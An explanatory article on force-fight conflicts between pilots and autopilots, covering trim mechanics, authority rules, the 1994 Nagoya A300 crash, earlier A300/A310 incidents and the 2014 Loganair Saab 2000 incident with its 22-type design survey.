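# Force-Fight Conflicts Between Pilots and Flight Automation

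## How a pilot and flight automation share control of an aircraft

A force-fight conflict occurs when two controllers give opposing commands on the same axis of an aircraft at the same time. The axis may be pitch (nose up or down), roll or yaw (nose left or right), and the controllers may be a pilot and an autopilot, or two pilots who each have a set of controls. Such conflicts are possible on most large aircraft because several controllers can move the same control surfaces. On the 737 MAX airliner, for instance, the captain, the first officer and the autopilot can all move the same elevators on the tail, according to a system description by Boeing (2022). Usually only one of them is flying. When two act at once and disagree, the result depends on the aircraft's authority rule, also called arbitration, which is the logic that determines whose command moves the control surfaces.

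The term "force fight" originally described a conflict between actuators, not between a pilot and automation. Designers often attach two or more actuators to one control surface so that it still works if one fails. Each actuator drives the surface toward the position in its own command signal. If the signals or sensors differ slightly, the actuators can push against each other with full force while the surface barely moves. Neal (1974) examined this problem for NASA's Space Shuttle in *Force Sharing in High-Power Parallel Servo-Actuators*. Kowalski, Windelberg and colleagues (2018), in *Force Fight Compensation for Redundant Electro-Mechanical Flight Control Actuators*, expressed the effect as ΔF ≈ k·Δx, where ΔF is the force between the actuators, Δx is the difference in their positions and k is the stiffness of their attachments. Because k is large, a small difference in position produces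 a large force.

Engineers have good remedies for force fights between actuators, but these transfer badly to a cockpit. Neal compared several, including one that corrects each actuator toward the average load of the group and another that corrects it toward the middle value. Both work because the actuators are meant to do the same thing, so any difference between them is an error. A pilot trying to descend and an autopilot holding a climb are working toward different flight paths, and averaging their commands would achieve neither. Middle-value selection needs at least three signals, and one pilot with one autopilot supplies only two. Neal also rejected making one actuator the master and slaving the others to it, because a master that failed at full deflection would drive the healthy actuators there too. Any aircraft that gives one controller permanent priority runs a similar risk.

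### Elevator, stabilizer and trim

Pitch needs the most explanation, because on most jets two different surfaces control it.

The elevator is the hinged rear part of the horizontal tail. According to *Flight Controls*, a handbook chapter for pilots from the US Federal Aviation Administration, when the pilot pulls the column back, the elevator's trailing edge rises, the air pushes the tail down, and the aircraft rotates about its centre of gravity so that the nose comes up. Pushing forward does the reverse. The response is quick, but it lasts only as long as the pilot holds the column.

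Holding force on the control column for an hour is tiring, so pilots use trim. Trimming sets the tail so that the aircraft keeps its present attitude and speed with no force on the column. The pilot first sets the power and pitch attitude, then trims until the pressure disappears. Small aircraft do this with a tab on the elevator. Most jet transports instead use a motor and a long screw to pivot the whole horizontal stabilizer, the large surface that carries the elevator.

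The stabilizer moves slowly, but it is big. On the 737 it travels about 17 degrees, from 4.2 degrees nose-down to 12.9 degrees nose-up, according to the aviation blog Satcom Guru's *Stabilizer trim* (2018). A degree of stabilizer has more effect than a degree of elevator because it tilts the entire tail into the airflow, while the elevator bends only the rear of it. With enough travel, the stabilizer can overpower the elevator. The test pilot D. P. Davies, quoted in Satcom Guru's *Movable stabilizer* (2019), thought the stabilizer's power could be "a good servant when required but an impossible master when not required".

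An aircraft is out of trim when the stabilizer and the elevator oppose each other. It may still fly level, but only while a pilot or actuator holds the elevator against the stabilizer. Releasing the controls then causes a sharp pitch change. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance *Handling a trim runaway* mentions accidents in which pilots needed around 20 kg of push or pull to keep the aircraft straight and level.

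Pilots are also poorly placed to notice the problem. *LOC-I and aircraft trim systems*, a position paper on loss of control in flight from the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), argues that crews mostly have only indirect cues to the trim setting. It refers to numerous accidents and incidents in which crews never touched the trim switches, or did so only after a minute or two. Many aircraft have a trim wheel or indicator that shows the setting, but a pilot pushing or pulling against the column may not be looking at it.

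### The automatic systems

The autopilot moves the controls to hold a selected path, height or speed. The flight director computes the commands needed to follow a selected path. On most airliners, it displays these commands as cues for a pilot flying by hand, and an engaged autopilot follows the same guidance. On some aircraft, including some helicopters, the flight director also moves the controls when the crew engages it, so the name does not reliably indicate whether the system can move the control surfaces.

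Both systems work in modes, which are the goals the automation pursues, such as landing, holding an airspeed, or going around (abandoning a landing and climbing away). The crew selects most modes, but some changes happen automatically. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), which advises manufacturers on certifying autopilots and related functions, uses the term "mode reversion" for an automatic return to an earlier or default mode, and warns that the crew may not expect it. A force-fight conflict can begin this way even when every component is working correctly, because the pilot and the autopilot are flying toward different goals.

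An override is a manual input against an automatic system that is still engaged. A disconnect switches the system off, whether the pilot presses a button or the system's own logic triggers it. An override is not always a mistake. The FAA gives the example of a pilot who must manoeuvre at once to avoid another aircraft and has no time to disconnect first. It also describes a pilot who applies a small, slow pressure for some time, intending to help the autopilot through a manoeuvre.

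In older aircraft, cables and rods link the column to the control surfaces, sometimes with hydraulic help. Fly-by-wire replaces that link with an electrical one and generates the feel of the controls artificially. Software called the control law converts stick movement into surface movement, and the conversion can be indirect. Pulling back may command a rate of rotation, for example, and the software then chooses the elevator angle that produces it. Some fly-by-wire aircraft also trim themselves while the pilot flies by hand, which reduces the pilot's work but removes the column force that pilots used to feel when the aircraft was out of trim.

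Flight envelope protection is control logic that limits or replaces pilot commands near a stall, an overspeed or an extreme attitude. The stick pusher, common on transport jets, is a similar mechanical protection that moves the column forward to prevent a stall. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the protection can act inside the control law without moving the stick, so a pilot can be in conflict with the automation without feeling any opposing force.

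### Authority rules

*Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) sorts shared control into three arrangements. In trading, the human takes over from the automation. In supervision, the human sets the targets and the automation does the flying. In combined control, both act on the aircraft at the same time. A force-fight conflict is combined control with opposed aims. It commonly arises when the people involved believe they are trading, as when a pilot grabs the column and expects to have control while the autopilot is still engaged.

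What happens next depends on the authority rule. There are six main possibilities:

- The automation disconnects when the pilot pushes hard enough. On some aircraft types about 25 pounds (11 kg) of force on the column will switch off the autopilot, as the FAA notes.
- The automation yields but stays engaged. On some airliners a pilot can move the thrust levers by hand while the automatic thrust system remains on.
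- The automation resists. A system that steers a drone operator away from obstacles can push back through the stick, and the operator wins by pushing harder.
- The aircraft adds the commands together. On some fly-by-wire airliners, half forward on one pilot's stick and half back on the other's sum to nothing.
- One controller has priority. On the 737, moving the column against the electric trim stops the trim, a function known as column cutout, unless the crew has set a switch to bypass it, according to *Stabilizer description* (2018).
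- The automation locks the human out. An airliner with a hard limit on angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) will not exceed it, however far back the pilot pulls.

Aircraft combine these ways of sharing control. An airliner may have an autopilot that disconnects under force, a thrust system that yields to the pilot, and a control law with hard limits, all active within the same minute. A pilot who knows how one of them behaves cannot safely assume the others do the same.

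Each rule also depends on a measurement. An autopilot that disconnects at 25 pounds of force must sense that force, and it stays on if the pilot overrides it with only 20. Column cutout works only if the column moves. A rule may also cover only one of the two pitch surfaces. If the pilot overpowers the autopilot on the elevator while automatic trim keeps running, the pilot controls the faster surface but the automation still controls the stronger one. US certification rules forbid an autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew overrides it, but meeting that requirement means working out what the trim will do.

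In normal flight, a persistent elevator command means that the aircraft is out of trim, so automatic trim moves the stabilizer until the command is no longer needed. If the pilot pushes the nose down while the autopilot is commanding nose-up, the autopilot's command persists because the pilot is preventing it from taking effect. Unless the designers have allowed for this, the trim logic treats the pilot's push like any other lasting load and opposes the pilot by moving the stabilizer nose-up to relieve it.

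### An illustrative example of trim against elevator

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. An aircraft starts in trim. The pilot pushes the column forward and holds 4 degrees of nose-down elevator. Each degree of elevator has half the effect of a degree of stabilizer, so the push has the same effect as 2 degrees of nose-down stabilizer. Automatic trim moves the stabilizer nose-up at 0.2 degrees per second and does not stop.

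Call the elevator angle e, its relative effectiveness τ and the trim rate r. The net nose-down command after t seconds, in degrees of stabilizer, is

N(t) = τe − rt = 2 − 0.2t.

The trim cancels the pilot's input when N reaches zero, at t = τe/r = 10 seconds.

| Time (s) | Pilot's elevator | Stabilizer | Net command | If the pilot lets go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 down | 0 | 2 down | 0 |
| 5 | 2 down | 1 up | 1 down | 1 up |
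| 10 | 2 down | 2 up | 0 | 2 up |
| 15 | 2 down | 3 up | 1 up | 3 up |
| 20 | 2 down | 4 up | 2 up | 4 up |

The pilot begins with a clear nose-down command. Ten seconds later that command is gone, although the column is in the same position. By 20 seconds the aircraft has a nose-up command as strong as the original nose-down one, even though the pilot is still pushing forward.

The last column of the table shows the danger of letting go of the control column. Releasing it removes the elevator's 2 degrees almost instantly, while the stabilizer stays where it is because its motor needs time to bring it back. At 10 seconds the two surfaces balance, so the situation may look calm, but letting go would produce a nose-up command as large as the pilot's original input. Disconnecting the autopilot at that moment would stop further trim but would not undo the 2 degrees already there, so a pilot who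 eased off the control column after hearing the disconnect warning would get the full pitch-up.

The pilot can delay the loss of nose-down command by pushing harder. To keep the original 2 degrees of net nose-down command, the pilot must add elevator at 0.4 degrees per second. If the elevator stops at 15 degrees, the pilot reaches the stop after 27.5 seconds. Eraslan and colleagues would describe this as using up the "capacity for maneuver", which they define for an aircraft as the distance between a control input and its limit. The net command then shrinks until, at 37.5 seconds, the stabilizer has cancelled full elevator. If the trim has travel left after that, no column movement can hold the nose down, and the pilot has to stop the trim and run it back.

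A real aircraft's speed would change as it pitched, altering the force on both surfaces, and its natural stability would resist some of the motion. Trim rates also differ between aircraft and flight conditions. Still, an input that keeps growing will overcome a constant one. FAA guidance recommends a "bark before bite" alert for significantly out-of-trim conditions, early enough for the crew to have their hands on the controls before the autopilot disconnects.

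## Nagoya 1994: a pilot pushed down while the autopilot trimmed up

On 26 April 1994, automatic trim that opposed a pilot's push on the control column led to the crash of China Airlines flight 140 at Nagoya, Japan. The Airbus A300-600R, arriving from Taipei, pitched up, stalled and hit the ground beside the runway, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) is the fullest account and draws on the flight data and cockpit voice recordings. The investigators found that no malfunction contributed to the accident and that the autopilot and trim system worked as Airbus had designed them.

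### The last hundred seconds

The first officer was flying by hand, having switched off both autopilots two and a half minutes earlier with the captain's agreement. The night was clear and the aircraft was on the normal descent path. At 20:14:05 local time, at about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the go-around lever. This lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever and moves in the same direction as a pilot's fingers when they grip the knob. The Commission thought he had either mistaken it for the button that disconnects automatic thrust or caught it while adjusting the power.

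The lever increased thrust and put the flight director into go-around mode. The captain noticed within five seconds and told the first officer to "disengage it". The first officer seems to have switched off the automatic thrust, but the flight director stayed in go-around mode. The aircraft levelled off at about 1,040 feet and drifted above the descent path, so the first officer pushed the column forward to get back down to it.

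At 20:14:18 both autopilots came on and began to fly a go-around, because the flight director was in go-around mode. Neither pilot mentions engaging them on the voice recording, and the Commission could not determine who did. The crew may have hoped to select landing mode and let the autopilots recover the descent path. In comments printed with the Commission's report, France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, said it thought the first officer had probably engaged them without telling the captain. It noted that the captain next told him to watch outside and push the nose down, which suggests the captain thought the first officer was still flying by hand.

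The flight recorder shows what the two tail surfaces did next.

| Time | Stabilizer (degrees nose-up) | Elevator (degrees nose-down) | Aircraft pitch (degrees nose-up) | Airspeed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:18 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 145 | Autopilots engage |
| 20:14:25 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 146 | First officer pushing |
| 20:14:31 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 141 | Aircraft descending |
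| 20:14:37 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 138 | Stabilizer fully nose-up |
| 20:14:49 | 12.3 | 9.9 | 5.5 | 129 | Autopilots off |
| 20:14:57 | 12.3 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 127 | Automatic thrust increase |
| 20:15:03 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 128 | Captain takes control |
| 20:15:11 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 21.5 | 135 | Captain decides to go around |
| 20:15:18 | 11.3 | 14.1 | 36.2 | 124 | Steep climb |
| 20:15:25 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 52.2 | 87 | Stall |

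The stabilizer moved 7 degrees in about 18 seconds, or nearly 0.4 degrees per second. The first officer kept adding nose-down elevator, but he could not offset the stabilizer's movement because the whole stabilizer, including the elevators, has about three times the area of the elevators alone.

For a few seconds the push appeared to work. The first officer had also reduced thrust, which lowered the nose, and at about 20:14:26 the aircraft began to descend. Then the stabilizer's effect exceeded the elevator's, and the nose started to rise again even though he was pushing harder than before.

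The captain could not feel the resistance in the column. He told the first officer twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode and repeatedly told him to push. The first officer could feel the resistance, but he did not tell the captain he was having trouble until 20:14:51. The Commission thought stress had probably delayed him, since he had made the original mistake and was now following one instruction after another.

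By then he had switched the autopilots off. That ended the force-fight conflict, but it left the stabilizer at 12.3 degrees nose-up. "I still cannot push it down," he told the captain. Six seconds later the angle of attack passed 11.5 degrees and triggered a protection called alpha floor, which sets maximum thrust to prevent a stall. On this aircraft more thrust also raises the nose, and the elevator had little travel left to counter that effect.

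The captain took control at 20:15:03, pushed the column fully forward and pulled the thrust back, apparently still hoping to land. Eight seconds later he decided to go around and increased thrust again. The aircraft was already pitched up more than 21 degrees, and the added thrust drove the nose higher. The first officer then retracted the flaps, which probably raised the nose further. The captain used the trim switch only in short bursts, and the Commission concluded that he did not know the stabilizer's position. Pitch peaked at nearly 53 degrees. The aircraft stalled, reached about 1,730 feet and fell, hitting the ground at about 20:15:45.

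The US accident investigation agency, the NTSB (1994), described the same sequence in a letter to the FAA while the Japanese inquiry was still under way. The letter and the final Japanese report both give a starting stabilizer angle of 5.27 degrees and 18 seconds of travel, but the letter gives a final angle of 12.8 degrees and the report gives 12.3. The report's figure is probably more accurate, since it appears in both the narrative and the table of recorded values. The difference does not affect the explanation of the accident.

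### Why pushing did not disconnect the autopilot

The A300-600 had no single authority rule for a pilot who pushed against the autopilot. The result depended on the mode:

- In most modes, a force of about 15 kg (33 pounds) on the column disconnected the autopilot.
- While the autopilot was capturing the glide slope, the radio beam that marks the descent path, the pilot could make small corrections without disconnecting it. Airbus called this "supervisory override".
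- In go-around mode, and in the last part of an automatic landing, no amount of force disconnected the autopilot. A push of about 20 kg released the elevator from the autopilot's motor, and the autopilot took it back when the pilot let go. Automatic trim kept running the whole time.

The last rule was meant to protect pilots from a faulty autopilot. If the motor drove the elevator hard in one direction, the pilot could overpower it through a mechanical torque limiter, without waiting for a computer to detect the fault. But the limiter released only the elevator, so at Nagoya, where the autopilot was working properly, the trim system could still work against the first officer's push.

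The two investigations describe this rule differently. According to the NTSB, 33 pounds of force disconnected the autopilot above 1,500 feet, but below that height force had no such effect in land or go-around mode. According to the Commission, force did not disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode at any height. The manual pages reproduced in the Commission's report support its version, since they exempt land and go-around modes without mentioning 1,500 feet. Under either version, the first officer's push could not have disconnected the autopilots, because the aircraft was in go-around mode and well below 1,500 feet.

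He had few other ways to discover the problem. The recorder picked up the sound of the control-wheel trim switches three times while the autopilots were on. According to the NTSB, these switches disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but in land and go-around modes they neither disconnected it nor moved the stabilizer. The crew also could not leave go-around mode just by pressing the landing-mode button. They first had to select a different vertical mode and a different lateral mode, and the Commission inferred that they had pressed only the landing-mode button.

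The trim also moved silently. In manual flight, continuous use of the trim switches set off a sound that Airbus called the "whooler". Airbus had intended it to sound during automatic flight as well. When the UK Civil Aviation Authority evaluated the aircraft, it found that the whooler sounded too much during the flare, when the nose comes up just before touchdown, and asked Airbus to reduce this. Airbus removed the sound whenever the autopilot was in command. The Commission found that Airbus had not adequately studied whether crews needed the sound, or a substitute, to notice an out-of-trim condition. The remaining cues were an indicator and two turning wheels on the central pedestal, in a dark cockpit where both pilots had reason to be looking outside.

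### The earlier incidents

Nagoya was at least the fourth time a crew had pushed against this family of autopilots and ended up out of trim. In March 1985 the autopilot of an A300-600 was holding an altitude when the crew, evidently believing it was off, tried to continue a descent. The stabilizer ran to its nose-up stop while the elevators went to full nose-down, and when the crew added power the nose rose to 24 degrees. They recovered after a change of autopilot mode made the trim run nose-down.

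Airbus responded by adding the 15 kg disconnect, which the French authorities approved in 1988. The disconnect did not work in go-around mode or during the last part of an automatic landing. The Nagoya aircraft was built with this modification, but the autopilot was in go-around mode, so pushing on the control column did not disconnect it.

In January 1989, the captain of an older A300 accidentally triggered the go-around levers on approach to Helsinki, just as the first officer did at Nagoya. He pushed the column to spare the passengers an abrupt pull-up, and the trim moved in the opposite direction. The nose rose to 35.5 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots before the crew recovered by trimming manually. Both pilots had still believed the autopilot was engaged after it disconnected.

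The most violent of the earlier cases involved an Interflug A310, a smaller relative of the A300, at Moscow on 11 February 1991. Air traffic control told the crew to go around. The aircraft was light and climbed steeply, so the pilot pushed forward on the control column to reduce the climb. The autopilot moved the stabilizer to 12 degrees nose-up against 14 degrees of nose-down elevator. At 1,503 feet the autopilot switched to a mode for capturing the selected altitude. In that mode, unlike the previous one, force on the column could disconnect the autopilot, and the pilot's continued pushing did so.

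The disconnect came too late to help, because the stabilizer had already moved. The nose rose to 88 degrees, the speed dropped to 30 knots, and the aircraft stalled. It then climbed and stalled repeatedly, reaching 11,755 feet in the fourth climb. The crew recovered after reducing thrust and inadvertently moving the trim. According to the German investigation, as summarised by the Commission, they had thought the autopilot was still engaged and did not recognise that the aircraft was out of trim.

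The NTSB counts three severe pitch-ups at Moscow rather than four climbs, and attributes the disconnect to the aircraft passing 1,500 feet. The mode change at almost exactly that height explains the disconnect better, since it fits the rule in the manual. The NTSB had also heard of a similar event involving an Eastern Airlines A300 near Atlanta in 1987, which it was still trying to confirm when it wrote to the FAA. The Japanese report does not list that event among the earlier incidents.

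### The software change that waited for a repair

On 24 June 1993, ten months before the accident, Airbus issued a service bulletin that would extend the force disconnect to go-around mode above 400 feet. The Commission concluded that this change would have prevented the out-of-trim condition at Nagoya. The recorded figures support that conclusion, because the autopilots were on only above 400 feet and overriding the elevator took about 20 kg of push, more than the 15 kg needed for a disconnect.

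Airbus classed the change as "Recommended" rather than "Mandatory". The bulletin listed it under operational benefits and passenger comfort, alongside items such as smoother altitude changes. Airbus asked airlines to make the change as soon as staff and facilities were available.

China Airlines received the bulletin in July 1993 and accepted it, but judged it not urgent. The change required new software in both flight control computers on each aircraft, and the airline did not have the equipment to install it. The airline decided to have each computer modified when it next went to the manufacturer's Singapore workshop for repair. This may have looked reasonable, since the airline had sent four failed computers there in 1991 and eight in 1992. But none failed between the issue of the bulletin and the accident, so none was modified.

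The Commission attributed the airline's decision largely to how Airbus had presented the change. Airbus had told operators about the three earlier incidents but had not clearly explained what connected them or why the modification mattered. The workshop did not start modifying computers until December 1993, so an airline that wanted to act at once would have had to wait or look for another workshop.

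### Twelve causes and a dispute

The Commission listed twelve factors that caused the accident as a chain or in combination, and did not rank them:

1. The first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever, whose design made this possible during normal use of the thrust lever.
2. The crew engaged the autopilots in go-around mode and continued the approach.
3. The first officer kept pushing on the captain's instructions, despite strong resistance.
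4. The stabilizer moved against the elevators and put the aircraft out of trim.
5. No warning alerted the crew directly to the out-of-trim condition.
6. Neither pilot sufficiently understood the change of mode or the autopilot override, and Airbus's unclear manual contributed to this.
7. The captain misjudged the approach, took control late and did not take appropriate action.
8. Alpha floor increased thrust while the aircraft was out of trim, which raised the nose sharply and left less time to recover.
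9. Both pilots had inadequate awareness of the situation after the captain took control.
10. The pilots coordinated poorly.
11. The aircraft did not have the 1993 software change.
12. Airbus did not make that change mandatory, and the French authorities did not promptly order it.

The list does not settle how much an airline can expect of its pilots and how much the design must tolerate. From January 1991, Airbus warned crews in its manual that pushing against an engaged autopilot would not stop the automatic trim, and that this could be hazardous in land and go-around modes. It told pilots who saw abnormal behaviour to disconnect the autopilot and take over. The NTSB also read the manual as an instruction not to override the autopilot, except for the small corrections allowed during capture.

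The BEA put more weight on the crew's handling. In comments on a draft of the Japanese report, it argued that disconnecting an automatic system that behaves unexpectedly, and trimming away a heavy force on the column, are basic flying skills. It said the strong resistance was a clear sign of an out-of-trim condition, and both pilots had time to act on it. The BEA also pointed to the A300's emergency procedure for abnormal pitch behaviour, which has the pilot take hold of the manual trim wheel. Turning the wheel would have disconnected the automatic trim and the autopilot and brought the stabilizer back, without the crew having to work out what had gone wrong. The Helsinki crew had saved their aircraft by trimming manually.

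The French authorities had reasoned similarly before Nagoya. The Finnish and German inquiries into the Helsinki and Moscow incidents had found operational causes, and neither had recommended changing the autopilot. The authorities therefore thought better training and a clearer manual were enough. They rejected a new alarm because too many alarms can make flying less safe.

The Commission found the manual hard to follow. It described the override as protection against an abnormal autopilot, but also told pilots not to work against the autopilot, and did not specify when an override was appropriate. A pilot who suspected a fault could take the description as permission to push. The supervisory override may have reinforced that belief, because it involved pushing against an engaged autopilot as a normal technique. The captain had also flown the Boeing 747, and the Commission thought he might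 have expected the A300 to behave the same way.

Training had not reliably prepared pilots for this conflict. After the Moscow incident, Airbus's training contractor added a demonstration of autopilot misuse during a go-around. The first officer's record shows the demonstration as complete, but the Commission could not establish what he had practised. The captain's check sheet did not include it, and he had trained on a Thai simulator that, according to French and Taiwanese officials, did not reproduce the override in go-around mode.

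The BEA was right that the crew could have recovered. The captain took control 26 seconds after the stabilizer reached its limit, and sustained nose-down trim during that time might well have saved the aircraft. But four crews had now pushed against the automation and ended up out of trim. The crew at Moscow survived partly because they moved the trim by accident, so their survival is poor evidence that basic flying skills were an adequate safeguard. The Commission also thought routine training could do only so much to prepare people for a rare situation under severe stress, and it asked France to review the design with that in mind.

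### What became mandatory

Within a week of the accident, Taiwan ordered China Airlines to make the software change, and the airline finished the work by early September. In August, France made the change mandatory, along with revisions to the flight manual, and gave operators 24 months. The FAA's order took effect in November and gave US operators 60 days for the software and ten days for the manual. The Japanese order, which followed the French one, also covered several older A300 models. Airbus had told the NTSB that those models did not need a specific modification, although the Helsinki aircraft was one of these older models.

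The NTSB did not think the 1993 change went far enough. In its letter of 31 August 1994 it made three recommendations to the FAA:

- Pilots should receive immediate and recurrent training on the danger of opposing the autopilot in land or go-around mode.
- The autopilot should disconnect when a pilot applies a specified input to the flight controls or trim, whatever the height or mode.
- A noticeable alert should accompany any movement of the stabilizer, whether a pilot or the automation commanded it.

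The second recommendation addressed the 400-foot limit, below which the autopilot would not disconnect under force in land or go-around mode, even on a modified aircraft. Airbus argued that pilots so close to the runway would need only slight corrections, and that if one fought the autopilot, the forces would not become very high before landing. Disconnecting too easily also has drawbacks, and the same service bulletin included a measure to avoid unwanted disconnects when a pilot gripped the column firmly.

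The NTSB replied that the stabilizer would still have time to reach its limit before landing, which could cause a stall or a nose-down touchdown. The stabilizer at Nagoya took only 18 seconds to reach full nose-up, while an aircraft on a normal 3-degree descent at 140 knots takes about 32 seconds to come down from 400 feet. The Commission saw the same danger in a go-around begun from low altitude, where a pilot might push to hold the nose down before the aircraft had climbed back through 400 feet.

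The NTSB also compared the A300 and A310 with airliners from Boeing and Douglas. Those airliners used several methods to disconnect the autopilot or stop the trim, including column cutout on some designs. These methods worked at any height and in any mode. Only the two Airbus types appeared to lack a warning for stabilizer movement.

A warning sound would not have fully solved the problem. In September 1994, the pilot of an A310 approaching Orly, near Paris, trimmed nose-up by hand while pushing the column forward. The whooler, which warns of trim movement, sounded for ten seconds, but the nose rose to 59 degrees and the aircraft stalled before the crew recovered at 830 feet. Even a perfect rule for disconnecting the autopilot would not have helped, because the autopilot was already off.

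In its July 1996 final report, the Commission again asked for a force-based way to regain control at any height and in any phase of flight. It also recommended functions to prevent a prolonged override from putting the aircraft out of trim, which is closer to the approach in later certification rules on override.

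## The Saab 2000 near Sumburgh and the rule on overriding an autopilot

On the evening of 15 December 2014, lightning struck a Saab 2000 turboprop carrying 33 people near Sumburgh in Shetland. The aircraft, G-LGNO, belonged to the Scottish airline Loganair. Its pilots pulled back on their control columns while the autopilot trimmed nose-down, the reverse of the conflict at Nagoya twenty years earlier, when a pilot pushed down while the autopilot trimmed up. The aircraft dived to about 1,100 feet above the sea before the pilots recovered it. Nobody was injured.

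According to the *Report on the serious incident to Saab 2000, G-LGNO* (2016) by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), the only technical fault was a momentary loss of valid air data, which happened to disconnect the autopilot during the dive.

### Pulling against a 2,000-foot target

The commander was flying the approach with the autopilot engaged and holding 2,000 feet. His weather radar showed a storm cell just west of the airport, so he abandoned the approach and turned south. Lightning struck the aircraft as it came out of the turn, causing only minor damage. The autopilot continued to hold 2,000 feet.

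The commander had expected lightning to disconnect the autopilot. He had 4,640 hours on an older type, the Saab 340, and only 143 on the Saab 2000. Loganair's simulator training for the 340 included a lightning strike that disabled both generators and therefore the autopilot. Saab's records gave some support to that expectation for the 340. Of 13 reported strikes, one had disconnected the autopilot and five others had cut generator power. None of the three strike reports for the Saab 2000 mentioned a disconnect.

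He took the controls and pulled, and the co-pilot also made nose-up inputs. Both later remembered hearing the disconnect warning and seeing the aircraft descend immediately. The flight recorder shows that the autopilot stayed engaged and the aircraft climbed. Because the climb took it above the selected altitude, the autopilot trimmed nose-down to bring it back.

This continued for about two and a half minutes. The aircraft climbed in steps towards 4,000 feet, with two brief descents when the pilots eased their pull. At the top they were pulling with more than 80 pounds (36 kg) of force and the column was almost fully back, but the nose began to drop. The trim had reached nearly 9 degrees nose-down, out of a possible 10.

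At 19:13:06 the autopilot disconnected, with the aircraft at about 3,600 feet and its nose 10 degrees down. One of the autopilot's two computers had received bad air data, or none, for at least 99 milliseconds. The automatic trim stopped, and the trim switches on the pilots' control wheels, which had no effect while the autopilot was engaged, began to work. The aircraft kept accelerating and reached 19 degrees nose-down, a descent rate of 9,500 feet per minute and 330 knots before the pilots pulled out of the dive. That speed was 80 knots over the limit and about 12 knots faster than Saab had flown the type in certification tests.

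Without the data fault, the autopilot would not have disconnected itself until the aircraft was 17 degrees nose-down, so the crew would have started their recovery lower and in a steeper dive. The commander still suspected an elevator failure afterwards. He separated the two control columns, a procedure meant for a jammed control, and landed safely at Aberdeen with each column moving only its own elevator.

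### Why a full pull was not enough

Unlike the A300, the Saab 2000 has a fixed stabilizer. Its trim system moves the elevators without moving the column. Apart from small stability corrections, the elevator angle is the sum of the column and trim commands, so the pilots and the autopilot were adding opposing commands to the same elevators.

At high speed the trim could contribute more than the column. The column moves back by at most 12 degrees. At low speed each degree of column commands 2 degrees of elevator, but this ratio falls as the aircraft speeds up, reaching 0.53 at 274 knots. The trim moves more slowly at high speed, but its range stays the same. If k is the ratio, then with the column fully back and the trim fully nose-down the elevator angle, measured nose-up, is

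E = 12k − 10.

At low speed k is 2, so a full pull overcomes the autopilot's command and leaves the elevator 14 degrees nose-up. Near the aircraft's maximum speed, a full pull commands only 6.4 degrees, and the elevator ends up 3.6 degrees nose-down. The two commands cancel when k is about 0.83. In a dive, the same pull commands less and less elevator because k falls as the speed rises.

The autopilot had no logic to break this cycle. It would disconnect at extreme pitch or bank angles but not for excessive speed, and it kept trimming nose-down after the aircraft passed its 250-knot limit.

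### Why the crew missed the cautions

The pilots could have disconnected the autopilot at any time with a button on either control wheel. The AAIB thought the designers had probably expected pilots to press it before moving the controls. If a pilot forgot, the unusual force on the column was supposed to make it clear that the autopilot was still engaged. Overriding it took about 25 pounds of extra force in pitch and 50 in roll. But pilots rarely fly against an engaged autopilot and are unlikely to recognise how it feels. Just after a lightning strike, damaged controls were an obvious explanation for the extra force.

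The next safeguard was a set of cautions that come on when a pilot overrides the autopilot. At first, an amber P (for pitch) or R (for roll) flashes at the top of the main flight display. After ten seconds of continuous override, the letter becomes steady, a caution message appears, a master caution light flashes and a chime sounds once. The recorder shows that the roll caution came on as the aircraft climbed through 2,100 feet and the pitch caution came on 8 to 16 seconds later. The roll caution stayed on for two and a half minutes, and the pitch caution for most of that time.

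The commander did not recall seeing or hearing any caution, and he did not know what the P meant. The co-pilot remembered seeing letters, possibly "PB", and wondered whether the flight controls were running their pre-flight self-test.

Saab's manual would not have helped them much. It described the flashing letters as a sign of mistrim, without mentioning that a pilot's own pull could cause them, and it had no checklist for them. The display also showed "AP" whether the autopilot was on or off, changing only from green to white. The commander believed that using the trim switches would disconnect the autopilot, as it does on the Saab 340. He said he was using them, which may have strengthened his belief that the autopilot was off.

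The AAIB attributed the missed cautions mainly to cognitive tunnelling, in which a person under stress attends to a few prominent or expected cues and misses the rest. It cited a simulator experiment by Dehais and colleagues (2013) with 28 pilots. The experimenters told the pilots to expect one of five events and showed them the associated warnings. Every pilot then faced a landing gear failure, and half also faced windshear. Of those who faced windshear, 57% missed the gear warning, while all the others noticed it. These pilots knew which sounds to listen for, whereas the Loganair crew did not know that their own pulling could trigger a caution.

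The cautions would have mattered less under a different rule for overriding the autopilot. The AAIB calculated that an autopilot designed to disconnect at about 25 pounds of force would have done so some 20 seconds after the strike, at about 2,200 feet. If the autopilot had stayed on but its trim had not opposed the pilots, the commander could have kept control, though the column would have been heavier to move.

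### The survey of 22 airliner types

To find out how unusual the Saab was, the AAIB compared the autopilots of 22 airliner types. Only the Saab 2000 still combined three attributes:

- Force on the column moves the elevator but does not disconnect the autopilot.
- The automatic trim can run against the pilot's input.
- The main trim switches do nothing and do not disconnect the autopilot.

Every other type had at least one way out for a pilot who did not realise the autopilot was on.

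| What a pilot can do without pressing the disconnect button | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the autopilot by force on the column or stick | Fly-by-wire Airbus types, modified A300 and A310, Boeing 777 and 787, Boeing 737 NG built from 2015, ATR 42 and 72 built from 1993, Bombardier Q400, Embraer 145 and 170 to 195 |
| Disconnect it with the trim switches | Boeing 737 Classic and earlier 737 NG, earlier ATR 42 and 72, Bombardier CRJ700 and 900, Embraer 120, Saab 340, modified Fokker 70 and 100 |
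| Disconnect it with the trim switches, and override it without opposing trim | Boeing 747, 757 and 767 with one autopilot engaged |
| None of these | Saab 2000 |

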